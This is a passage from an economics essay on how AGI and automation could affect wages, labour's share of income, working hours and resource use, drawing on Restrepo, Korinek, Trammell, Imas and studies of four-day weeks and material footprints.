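| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
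| Desk work | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Both | 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 4% |
| Both | 100,000 | 25,100 | 1 | 0.4% |

When machines can do only desk work, everybody moves to hands-on work, and cheap desk work raises their pay tenfold. When machines can also do hands-on work, output rises 2.6 times and the wage falls by 80%, to twice what it was without any machines. More compute then no longer helps workers.

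The fall happens because engineers learned how to automate hands-on work late, when compute was already plentiful. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition. If engineers had known how to automate both kinds of work from the start, firms would have begun automating hands-on work once they had 400 units of compute. The wage would have risen gradually from 0.5 to 1 and stayed there. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition, in which total wages never fall.

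The price of compute is a clue to which transition the world is in. It falls steadily in a compute-binding transition but can jump in an algorithm-binding one. In the example, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 when machines learn hands-on work. Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, points out that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although there is far more compute in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in rental prices at about 30% in the first months of 2026. These increases look more like the algorithm-binding case, in which wages can drop suddenly, but a few months of prices during a building boom are weak evidence.

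In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how wages change as machines master increasingly complex tasks. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, wages collapse when machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if tasks are automated faster than machines are built and displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. The paper compares business as usual with AGI arriving after 20 years and after five. In both AGI scenarios, wages rise at first and then collapse.

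This seems to contradict Restrepo's conclusion mostly because the starting points differ. Korinek and Suh's collapse resembles the fall from 5 to 1 in the table, while Restrepo's guarantee compares 1 with 0.5.

### Why total wages can't fall below their old level

Restrepo proves the guarantee by imagining a zone without AGI. Suppose 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move there and work as people did before. Output scales in proportion to inputs, so they produce 1% of the old output. The old economy had no compute, so all its output went to wages, and the group's output equals 1% of the old wage bill.

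The rest of the economy loses what these workers added to output, which in a competitive market equals their current pay. Competitive markets already maximise output, so no rearrangement can increase it. The loss must therefore be at least as large as the gain, and current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. In the example, a desk worker and a hands-on worker would produce 1 unit between them in the zone, but they earn 1 each outside it.

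Workers gain only because machines are better at some tasks than at others. If hands-on work took 1 unit of compute, as desk work does, instead of 4, the wage would be 0.5, the same as without machines. Better algorithms can therefore hurt workers if they reduce the compute needed for those workers' tasks faster than for everyone else's.

The proof is limited because its comparison is with an economy without compute, unlike today's. To keep their present pay, people who withdrew from today's economy would have to take some of its computers with them. So the argument guarantees only that wages plus the earnings of today's compute won't fall. In the example, when machines learn hands-on work, total wages fall from 500 to 100 while the owners' income rises from 500 to 2,500. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, also doubt that moving from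 today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They cite evidence that wages tend to fall when machines take over workers' most expert tasks.

### Scarce land and energy

The zone must also be able to get everything else it needs, such as land. Suppose ten tenant farmers grow 100 sacks of grain on a field, pay 30 in rent and keep 70. If machines can now grow enough on the same field to cover a rent of 90, the farmers must match that or leave. If they stay and farm as before, they keep only 10 sacks, so they can no longer afford the land even though they can still do the same work.

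Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in this case but thinks workers' losses would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if AGI didn't expand that supply, income from everything other than compute would still rise. He argues that people own land and energy just as they own their labour. The proof works as before if the people who withdraw take their land with them. In the farming example, the farmers and the landlord together still receive 100.

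But the tenant farmers don't own the field, and wealth is far more concentrated than the ability to work. The reply shows that society as a whole can't lose, but it doesn't show that workers can't. AGI would also need energy and materials, so it may make them scarcer before it makes them more abundant.

Thompson and colleagues raise similar doubts about materials such as rare earths, which nobody can make from labour or compute. They also question whether workers would still earn what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

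### How far machines are from human capacity

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't exceed the human share of total computing capacity. He cites estimates that a brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second. At $10^{17}$ each, eight billion people would perform $8 \times 10^{26}$. Restrepo puts machine capacity at $10^{21}$, so it would have to double about 20 times to match that of people.

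That figure dates from early 2023 and is far out of date. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch figures that imply about 44 million by July 2026. An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*), so total capacity in July 2026 was about $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations a second. That leaves about 13 doublings instead of 20.

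These are theoretical peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls an imperfect proxy for real performance. Counting 16-bit operations, which are more precise, would halve the capacity and add one doubling.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, doubling about every nine months. If that rate continued, machines would match people within 7 to 12 years, depending on the estimate for the brain.

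| Operations per second in a human brain | Doublings left, from July 2026 | Years at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 10 | 7 |
| $10^{17}$ | 13 | 9.5 |
| $10^{18}$ | 16 | 12 |

But that pace is hard to sustain. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so growth of 2.6 times a year requires spending on them to double every year. AI companies already spend nearly \$1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, almost 1% of world output. After nine and a half years of doubling, they would be spending about seven times today's world output. Matching people at $10^{17}$ operations would take about 31 years if annual spending stayed at its current level, and about 22 years at ten times that level. Epoch AI also concludes that compute can keep growing this fast only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

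Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for assuming that compute will grow. They point out that annual gains in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2018, and that AI chips face the same physical limits. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that, in many tasks machines can already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of AI halved every year.

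The brain comparison may also mislead, because the model depends on the compute needed to replace a worker, and nobody knows how that compares with the compute of a brain. Better software has repeatedly cut compute requirements. Thompson and colleagues report that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have.

Once machine capacity matched human capacity, the labour share could still be as high as 50%, even if machines could do all bottleneck work by then. After machine capacity had doubled three times from that point, the limit would be 11%, and after ten doublings it would be 0.1%.

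### What past estimates of substitution can tell

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour look reassuring because they imply that more machines make workers better off. Michael Knoblach, Martin Roessler and Patrick Zwerschke (2020), whose review of 2,419 estimates Trammell and Patel cite, put the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, which is low enough for capital's share of income to fall as machines accumulate.

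But these estimates come from an economy in which machines needed people. In the example with 100 workers, an economist who collected data while machines did only the desk work would find an elasticity of exactly 1 and a steady labour share of 50%. The economist could not tell from the data that the elasticity was about to become infinite, because the change comes from a new technology, not from more of the old machines.

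The economist Philip Trammell told Patel that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated, because even when a machine does the last step alone, people helped to make the machine. Across the whole supply chain, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50%. No country has produced data on what happens when that share reaches 100%.

The estimates also leave out consumers' preferences. Even if a robot can do everything a nurse does, the nurse's pay depends on whether patients accept the robot instead.

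### When the person is part of the product

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anybody would insist on a human therapist if an AI could work like a team of the best in the world, always available and never tired. Thompson and colleagues think this assumption fails in sport, where people pay to see humans struggle. If no amount of compute can replace a footballer, Restrepo's limit on pay doesn't apply to footballers. His conclusion about growth probably still holds, because output can keep rising as long as machines can do enough of the work.

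Trammell expects the labour share to fall in the long run, but he also gives one of the clearest arguments against his own view, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people get satisfaction $u$ from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$:

$$u = 10\,(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can provide at most 1, so people could live well without any human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and the price of a good or service is proportional to the satisfaction its last unit adds. With one unit of human services per person, the share of spending that goes to human services changes as follows.

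| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have more than one unit of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity cuts their price by more than half, so total spending on them falls. In the long run, almost all spending goes to human services, even though people care about them much less than about machine-made goods. Most models of automation rule out this shift in spending because they treat machines and consumer goods as a single kind of output. In those models, labour keeps its share of income only if making machines also requires people.

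Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks something like this will happen to part of the economy. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because of who provides them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and art. Machines can already make coffee, but after Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, it decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

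The argument depends on what people buy as they grow richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the extra income on other things. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in 2021 that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors, and price changes explain the rest. Today the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

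Imas and Graelin Mandel also tested directly whether people value human work differently, by asking them to bid for art prints. When bidders believed that only one copy existed instead of many, they valued a human-made print 44% more, but an AI-made print only 21% more. This is decent evidence that people see AI-made objects as replaceable. It applies less to nurses or teachers, because exclusivity doesn't make them more valuable to most patients or pupils. The experiment also didn't measure how much of their income people would spend on human services.

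Imas claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will stay near its current level. A small share of a much larger output can still support good pay. If the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same if output grew tenfold and double if it grew twentyfold.

### Why Trammell still expects the share to fall

Trammell doubts that human services will be the only thing that stays scarce. Natural resources, beaches and patented inventions may also stay scarce and take a growing share of spending. Some machine-made goods, such as weapons, lawsuits and advertising, help mainly those who have more of them than their rivals, so people may never have enough of them.

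Time is also limited. A concert costs an evening as well as the price of the ticket, and the better the machine-made alternatives become, the more the audience gives up by going. Trammell gives the example of someone who prefers a driverless taxi and wouldn't take one with a driver even if it were free. To capture this, he changes the formula to

$$u = (1-L)\,N\,(1 - e^{-K}) + L$$

where $L$ is now the fraction of time spent on human services and $N$ is the quality of machine-made goods. When $N(1-e^{-K})$ exceeds 1, people want no human services at all.

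Trammell's strongest argument is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend almost everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola can limit the supply of its original drink as it likes, but the drink's share of American soda sales fell from more than 50% in 1940 to less than 20% today because rivals kept bringing out new drinks. AI could speed up such invention and raise the limit on what machine-made goods can offer, which is fixed at 10 in Trammell's first formula.

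Someone who always wants more capital will save more than others and eventually own most of the wealth. When machines can build machines without people, that person's investment employs nobody. Patel notes that the richest people already keep most of their wealth in shares and let it grow. Imas answers that owners have usually also wanted other people's admiration and spent money to get it.

Imas and Trammell disagree most about what we can learn from how today's rich spend their money. Imas points to their handmade clothes, private chefs and personal trainers. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that the rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, and that we are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet still spend almost nothing on human performers. The spending of the rich shows what people do with more money when the range of goods stays the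 same, but that range keeps growing.

Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. If machines do a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, but patients will pay extra for a person to explain the result and support them, the doctor still has a job. Education, care, hospitality and similar services provide nearly 50 million American jobs, about a third of the total. But most of those jobs exist at least partly because no machine can do the work yet, so the number doesn't show how much customers care about having a person. To measure that, researchers would have to ask patients and parents what they would pay to keep a person in each task if a machine did it equally well. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected such data.

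## Whether output can grow while people work less

If machines do more of the work, people can take some of the gain as free time. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought people would then share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks, because most of them would still need a little work to be content.

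The first forecast has held up, with income per person in Britain and the United States already more than four times its 1930 level. The second was far off. *The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) puts the working week of full-time British production workers at 47 hours in 1929. In 2000 it was still 42 hours for men and 39 for women.

Keynes thought people would soon have enough food, shelter and comfort, and would then prefer free time to more income. He admitted that the wish to be better off than the neighbours might have no limit, but he expected only a minority to keep pursuing wealth. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) instead attributes his mistake to the well-off taking most of the gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. That can't be the main reason, because hours fell slowly even when pay was rising fast for nearly everyone. If hours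 fall by 0.5% a year, roughly the long-run pace in rich countries, a 47-hour week takes about 230 years to shrink to 15 hours.

### How a higher wage changes working hours

Suppose a worker earns \$20 an hour and works 40 hours a week. If the wage rises to \$25, the worker can earn the same \$800 in 32 hours, and so can take more time off without losing income. Economists call this the income effect. But an hour off now costs \$25 in lost pay instead of \$20, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Either effect can be stronger in theory, so we have to look at whether people worked less as they got richer.

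They worked less. The table gives Huberman and Minns' figures for yearly hours per worker.

| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Sweden | 3,436 | 2,745 | 2,009 | 1,683 | 1,645 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |

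The figures up to 1913 cover full-time production workers and the later ones cover everybody with a job, so the spread of part-time work explains some of the later fall.

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor supply in the past, present, and future*, found that hours per person fell by about 0.46% a year in 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. They conclude that the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. In their model, if output per hour grows by a factor $\gamma$ each year, then

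$$\text{hours grow by a factor } \gamma^{-\nu} \quad \text{and consumption by a factor } \gamma^{1-\nu}$$

where $\nu$ measures how far the income effect outweighs the other. Most macroeconomic models assume that $\nu$ is zero, so hours never change. If output per hour grows 2% a year and $\nu$ is about 0.25, hours fall 0.5% a year. The table follows a 40-hour week for 50 years with that growth in output per hour, and assumes that pay keeps up with it.

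| Yearly change in hours | Income after 50 years | Working week after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times | 40 hours |
| −0.5% | 2.1 times | 31 hours |
| −1% | 1.6 times | 24 hours |
| −1.96% | Same as today | 15 hours |

If hours fall by 0.5% a year, income doubles over 50 years and hours fall by 22%. Keynes's fifteen-hour week is possible in the same period, half the time he allowed, but only if people accept no rise in income.

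Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, estimate that the world's output per hour has risen 24-fold since 1800, but income per person has risen only 15-fold, because people work less. They conclude that people took 35 to 40% of the gain as free time. That figure is the percentage by which hours fell. Output per hour grew about 1.4% a year and income per person about 1.2%, so measured in growth rates, only about 15% of the gain went into free time.

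The United States has been the main exception to the fall in working hours since 1950. Hours per American of working age have shown no clear trend, but only because many more women took jobs. Hours per worker have kept falling, by about 0.2% a year since 1970.

These records describe people whose income came mostly from wages. If automation instead raises what households receive from shares or cash payments, only the income effect applies, because people give up no more pay for an hour off than before. They might then cut their hours faster than people did in the past.

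### Why Americans work more than Europeans

Output per hour is now about the same in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden, according to Andreescu and colleagues. American output per person is 20 to 30% higher than in the leading European countries entirely because Americans work more. The average European worker works about 1,600 hours a year, or 35 hours a week for 47 weeks, compared with a world average of about 2,100 hours.

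Yearly hours in western Europe fell below those in the United States, Canada and Australia in the mid-1970s, and the gap then widened. In 2004, the economist Edward Prescott attributed the gap to taxes. A tax that pays for schools and health care lowers the reward for an extra hour of work, but doesn't make people poorer overall if they would have bought those services anyway. They then have no lost income to make up by working more (the income effect), so the lower reward leads them to work less (the substitution effect).

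Andreescu and colleagues object that European hours were falling long before modern taxes. This shows that taxes aren't needed to explain falling hours, but Prescott was explaining a gap that opened later. The same paper also cites surveys from more than 80 countries, in which high wages explain short hours better than high taxes do. But that evidence mainly compares rich countries with poor ones, and it doesn't explain why equally productive countries work different hours.

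Alberto Alesina and colleagues attributed most of the gap to unions and labour regulation. Holidays are the clearest example. In 2000 German workers had 42.5 days of holiday and Americans had 20. At eight hours a day, the difference is 180 hours, more than two fifths of the gap in yearly hours between the two countries. US law doesn't require employers to give paid leave. Alesina and colleagues added that a day off is worth more when family and friends have it too, which workers can't arrange by bargaining individually.

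Linda Bell and Richard Freeman pointed to inequality. Working longer helps people move up the pay scale, and the reward for moving up is larger where pay is more unequal. Boppart and Krusell suggest that slow growth in typical pay matters too, since workers whose wages don't rise have no reason to cut their hours. That fits the two decades after 1979, when typical American pay didn't grow.

Huberman and Minns doubt that the gap in working time between Americans and Europeans is recent. In 1900 American workers had only 5 days off a year, compared with 18 in Germany and 31 in Spain. Europeans worked longer weeks, but they were also poorer, and Americans worked more than their wages would predict. Huberman and Minns found that before 1913 hours were shorter where more men could vote and longer where wages were more unequal. Part of the gap remained after they adjusted for these factors, and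 they attribute some of that remainder to religion and attitudes to work that immigrants brought with them. In *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, Henning (2019) uses New Zealand's history to dispute the way they play down government policy.

Andreescu and colleagues think politics also explains most of the long decline in hours. The decline was fastest between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were strongest. Andreescu and colleagues attribute a similar fall in self-employed people's hours to changing social norms. But the self-employed can largely choose their own hours, so the fall in theirs is at least as good evidence for the income effect.

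It seems likely that rising incomes let people everywhere work shorter hours, and that laws and unions largely determined how much of the gain they took as holidays. In their preferred scenario for 2100, Andreescu and colleagues assume that workers everywhere will work about 1,000 hours a year. To get there from 1,600, hours would have to fall by about 0.6% a year, faster than Boppart and Krusell's long-run average.

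### Free time and lost work

Shorter hours raise living standards only if people want the time. Suppose two people each take home \$30 an hour. One works 1,800 hours a year and earns \$54,000, and the other works 1,500 hours and earns \$45,000. If the second person could have worked the extra 300 hours and refused, that time was worth at least \$9,000 to them, so the lower income leaves them no worse off. If they wanted the hours and couldn't get them, the time is worth less than \$9,000 to them, and perhaps almost nothing. Statistics on working hours are the same in both cases.

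Between 1929 and 1938, yearly hours per American worker fell from 2,316 to 1,756. The government was urging employers to share out scarce work during the Depression, and few workers would have considered the shorter hours leisure. Keynes had used the phrase "technological unemployment" for the unemployment that results when jobs disappear faster than people find new uses for labour, and he thought it would be temporary.

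Free time and income have gone to different people in the United States. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found in 2007 that the least educated adults had gained the most leisure (cited in Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025, *AI and the Extended Workday*). In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation was meanwhile lowering the pay of the least educated men, so some of the extra leisure is probably lost work. More recently, working hours have fallen most among young men, who have spent much of the freed time on video games. Either better games drew them away from work or less work was available to them.

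Working fewer paid hours adds little leisure if people spend the extra time cooking, cleaning and looking after children. In Europe women do 42% of the work that counts towards GDP but 54% of the total once housework is included.

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure of welfare that combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. For each country, they calculated the share of American consumption that would make life in the United States as good as life in that country. In their 2016 article, French GDP per person was 67% of the American level, but French welfare was 92%. Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality closed most of the gap. Jones and Klenow infer leisure from hours worked, so time off after a lay-off counts the same as a holiday. The results also depend on how much they assume people value an hour off.

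### Countries with fewer workers

Japan is a direct test of whether output can grow with less labour, because its working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s. Total GDP, the usual basis for comparison, grew 0.93% a year in Japan between 1990 and 2019 and 2.49% in the United States. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) instead divides output by the number of people aged 15 to 64. By that measure, Japan grew 1.44% a year and the United States 1.56%, according to a passage quoted by the blog Aussienomics.

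These rates imply that Japan produced about 31% more in 2019 than in 1990 with 14% fewer working-age people, while the United States doubled its output with 30% more working-age people. Between 1998 and 2019, output per working-age adult grew 31.9% in Japan and 29.5% in the United States. Japan also had the fastest growth on this measure among the seven largest rich economies between 2008 and 2019, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It grew 1.5% a year, compared with 1.4% in Germany, 1.3% in the United States, 1.1% in France, Britain and Canada, and −0.1% in Italy.

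The measure makes countries where many people work past 64 look more productive than they are, because it counts what those people produce but not the people themselves. If older workers produced 7% of Japan's output in 1998 and 13% in 2019, then without their share, output per working-age adult would have grown by 23% instead of 31.9%. Older Americans are also working more than they used to, so the correction would lower the US figure too. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that economists can use output per hour instead.

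Output per working-age adult also isn't the same as living standards, because retired people consume too. Between 1990 and 2019, Japan's output per working-age adult rose by 51%, but its output per person rose by only about 30%, because the working-age population shrank while the total population hardly changed. Much of the gain from higher productivity went to supporting more retired people. Many people want the free time that retirement gives them, but average income grows more slowly than productivity when a larger share of the population is retired.

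A shortage of workers may speed up automation. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries that aged faster adopted more industrial robots and patented more automation technology. They argue that middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so firms buy machines when workers of that age are scarcer. To check whether ageing led to automation and not the reverse, they used birth rates from decades earlier, which later robot purchases can't have influenced.

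In ageing countries, productivity grew faster in the industries that were easiest to automate than in other industries, but labour's share of their output fell. So ageing can encourage the investment that keeps output growing, but wages don't necessarily rise as fast as output. The evidence comes mainly from manufacturing, but an ageing country needs much more labour in nursing and home care, which are harder to automate.

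### Cutting the working week on purpose

Governments and employers can also cut hours without waiting for workers to grow richer. In the usual four-day week, staff work 80% of their previous hours for full pay and try to produce as much as before, according to *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* (2026), a plan for a new study. This arrangement differs from part-time work, which cuts pay, and from a compressed week, which fits the same hours into fewer days.

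Wen Fan of Boston College and colleagues ran the largest trial of a four-day week so far and published the results in July 2025. It covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Each organisation spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings. Employees answered questions about their wellbeing two weeks before the change and again after six months. Fan and colleagues compared them with employees at 12 companies that hadn't cut hours.

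Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. The changes were largest for burnout and job satisfaction and smallest for physical health, HealthDay reported. Better sleep and less tiredness accounted for much of the improvement. Wellbeing was still high a year after the trial began, and more than 90% of the organisations kept the shorter week.

Average hours fell from 39 to just over 34 a week, according to The Fiji Times' *How we think about the future*, so most people didn't get a full extra day off. To produce as much in 34 hours as in 39, employees would have to produce about 15% more per hour, which is about six years of growth at the recent American rate. A full four-day week would require 25% more, or about ten years of growth.

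The trial didn't measure company-wide productivity, so we can't tell whether they managed it. A company that keeps the shorter week presumably thinks it can afford it, but it may be accepting lower output in return for happier staff who are less likely to leave. The organisations volunteered, so they probably expected the change to work. Employees reported their own wellbeing and had a reason to report improvements, since they wanted to keep the time off. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing* noted that the organisations had coaching beforehand and that many were not-for-profits. Fan and colleagues want randomised trials, which would deal with the problem of organisations volunteering.

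Other studies also find health benefits. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (2026) reviewed 16 documents on shorter hours with full pay. All 11 that tested work–life balance found a significant improvement, as did 9 of the 11 that tested mental health and 7 of the 12 that tested general health. None found significant harm, though one reported a slight decline in how healthy manual workers felt. This is good evidence that people value the time, but it doesn't show how much output is lost.

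Laws can cover more workers than trials, but not every four-day-week law reduces hours. A 2022 Belgian reform lets employees fit a 38-hour week into four days of 9.5 hours, according to *Alternative work arrangements*. Starting in 2000, France did cut its legal week, from 39 hours to 35. French workers' average annual hours had already fallen from 1,558 in 1990 to 1,443 in 2000, while the American average rose from 1,840 to 1,878.

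French workers still produce about as much per hour as American workers, so shorter hours haven't made them unproductive. But this comparison favours France if its less productive workers are more likely to be unemployed, since output per hour counts only people who work. The effect of the 35-hour week is also hard to isolate because the French government cut employers' payroll taxes at the same time.

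### Has time saved by AI become free time?

Estimates of how much time AI saves vary widely. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that Danish chatbot users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Hamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* cites a 2025 report by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti that put the saving at 7.5 hours a week.

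If savings of 7.5 hours, almost a fifth of a 40-hour week, were common, firms should have noticed. In a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, 69% of firms used AI, but nearly 90% reported no effect on productivity over three years, according to The Noosphere's *Time Doesn't Trickle Down Either*. The Danish figure is more believable, though it also relies on people's own estimates and dates from late 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

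More than 80% of workers in the Danish study said they used the time they saved for more work, and fewer than 10% said they took it as time off, Futurism reported. If everyone had saved the same amount, the average user would have gained about six minutes of free time a week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' earnings.

Jiang and colleagues think AI has lengthened the working week. They used time diaries from 124,385 Americans between 2004 and 2023 and measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely its tasks resembled AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, the working week of people in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure grew by 3.75 hours relative to those at the 25th percentile. They also had less leisure time, particularly for relaxing, socialising and travelling.

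Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why AI has increased working hours. AI makes an hour of work more valuable, so people work more. It lets employers monitor staff more closely. And where workers have little bargaining power, or firms compete hard on price, the gains go to employers or customers, so workers don't become rich enough to want more time off. The increase in hours was larger in occupations and regions where a few employers dominated hiring.

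An effect of 3.75 hours is probably too large to come from chatbots alone. The official Danish records rule out an average change in hours of more than 1%, or about 22 minutes a week. The two studies measure slightly different things, since diaries include unpaid evening work that payroll records can miss. But the diaries cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, when few people relied on it, and exposed occupations may have changed for other reasons as the pandemic ended. Jiang and colleagues also find longer hours in exposed occupations over the whole period since 2004, so part of the pattern predates chatbots.

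In the past, people gained free time in whole blocks. According to Our World in Data, the typical American schedule by 1940 was eight hours a day, five days a week, and most later reductions in working time came as holidays, leave and earlier retirement. AI saves a few minutes at a time, and an employee who finishes an email early is still at work. If employers gave back the hour a week that Danish AI users save, those users would gain about six extra days of holiday a year.

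## Whether output has separated from energy and materials

Rich countries' economies have kept growing while each worker put in fewer hours, and Japan's has grown even as its working-age population shrank. Energy and materials have been harder to save than labour. World output has grown faster than the use of either (relative decoupling), but total use of both keeps rising. Of the three, carbon dioxide emissions are closest to levelling off, mainly because solar and wind power emit almost none.

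### Materials

The International Resource Panel, a scientific group within the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), adds up the weight of all the crops, timber, fossil fuels, metal ores, sand and gravel that people extract. The total rose 3.4-fold, from 27 billion tonnes in 1970 to 92 billion in 2017, while world output rose fourfold, according to *Global Resources Outlook Key messages* (2018). Output per tonne therefore rose by only about 0.3% a year.

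UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) puts global material use in 2024 at about 107 billion tonnes. Use is growing by more than 2.3% a year on average, according to *World resource extraction could surge 60% by 2060, UN warns* (2024). The projected 60% rise between 2020 and 2060 would be growth of about 1.2% a year, so even this projection implies that growth will slow by about half.

Output per tonne of material has stagnated in recent decades, according to a chart in WBCSD's *Global Resources Outlook 2024 Implications for Business* (2024). One reason is that much of the world's growth has come from countries building their roads, housing and power stations for the first time, which takes a lot of concrete and steel per dollar of output. People in rich countries still use six times as much material as people in poor ones, according to the International Resource Panel's *Rich countries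 use six times more resources* (2024).

Researchers in the REMASS project are not very hopeful that material use will slow once countries have built most of their roads. In the standard scenarios of their *Global material use and environmental impact under future economic scenarios* (2026), the world's stock of buildings, roads, vehicles and machinery grows between fivefold and almost ninefold from 2020 to 2100. That is 2.0 to 2.8% a year, about as fast as output usually grows. Only a scenario that combined slower economic growth with much less material per unit of output limited this growth.

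### Why imports change the result

Governments usually report domestic material consumption:

$$\text{domestic material consumption} = \text{extraction} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}$$

This measure counts imports by their own weight and leaves out the ore and fuel that foreign firms used to make them. A material footprint counts all the raw materials used to make what a country buys, wherever they come from.

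Suppose a country extracts 100 million tonnes of materials a year and trades nothing. It then closes the mines and steelworks that accounted for 30 million tonnes, and imports 10 million tonnes of metal goods instead. Its domestic material consumption falls to 80 million tonnes. If foreign mines extract 30 million tonnes to make those goods, its material footprint is still 100 million tonnes.

*The material footprint of nations* (2013), a study of 186 countries, found that the foreign resources countries used weighed about three times as much as the goods they traded. Several rich countries that seemed to have reduced their use of materials had reduced it by less than the official figures suggested, or not at all.

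Newer data are more favourable. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington (2026), in *Evaluating decoupling Evidence*, examined the footprints of 105 countries from 1970 to 2022 and found 25 in which material use seemed to separate from output. They don't think this will last. They extended the British data back to 1875 and concluded that the recent fall in Britain's footprint was a fluctuation within 147 years of growth. In any given year, richer countries used more material, and use rose more steeply at higher incomes.

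That last comparison doesn't prove much about the 25 countries, because a country can use more than its poorer neighbours and still be cutting back. They also compare each footprint with a sustainable level, which is a sensible test for environmental policy, but a footprint can be far too large and still shrink while output grows. Their better argument, about timing, cites a 2025 study which found that recent falls in a group of rich countries mostly reflected the housing boom and bust, and a 2024 study which found that material use in rich countries separated from output only when growth was slow. If so, faster growth from automation could restore the link.

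### Energy

The world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than it did in 2000, according to the International Energy Agency's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). But world output has more than doubled since then, so total energy use has risen by more than 40%.

Improvement in energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, has also slowed. Energy intensity fell by about 2% a year between 2010 and 2019 and has fallen by about 1.3% a year since then, according to Power Technology. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) reports an improvement of about 1% in 2024 and an estimated 1.8% in 2025, with more than 3% in China and more than 4% in India. Both economies are growing faster than the world average, so their energy use can still rise. In industry, the yearly gain has dropped from almost 2% to less than 0.5% since 2019, according to Electricity and Control's *Tracking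 energy efficiency progress globally* (2026).

Some rich countries have increased output without using more energy. American output was about 65% higher in 2024 than in 2000, while energy use was slightly lower, according to US government figures. Part of that saving came from importing goods that take a lot of energy to make.

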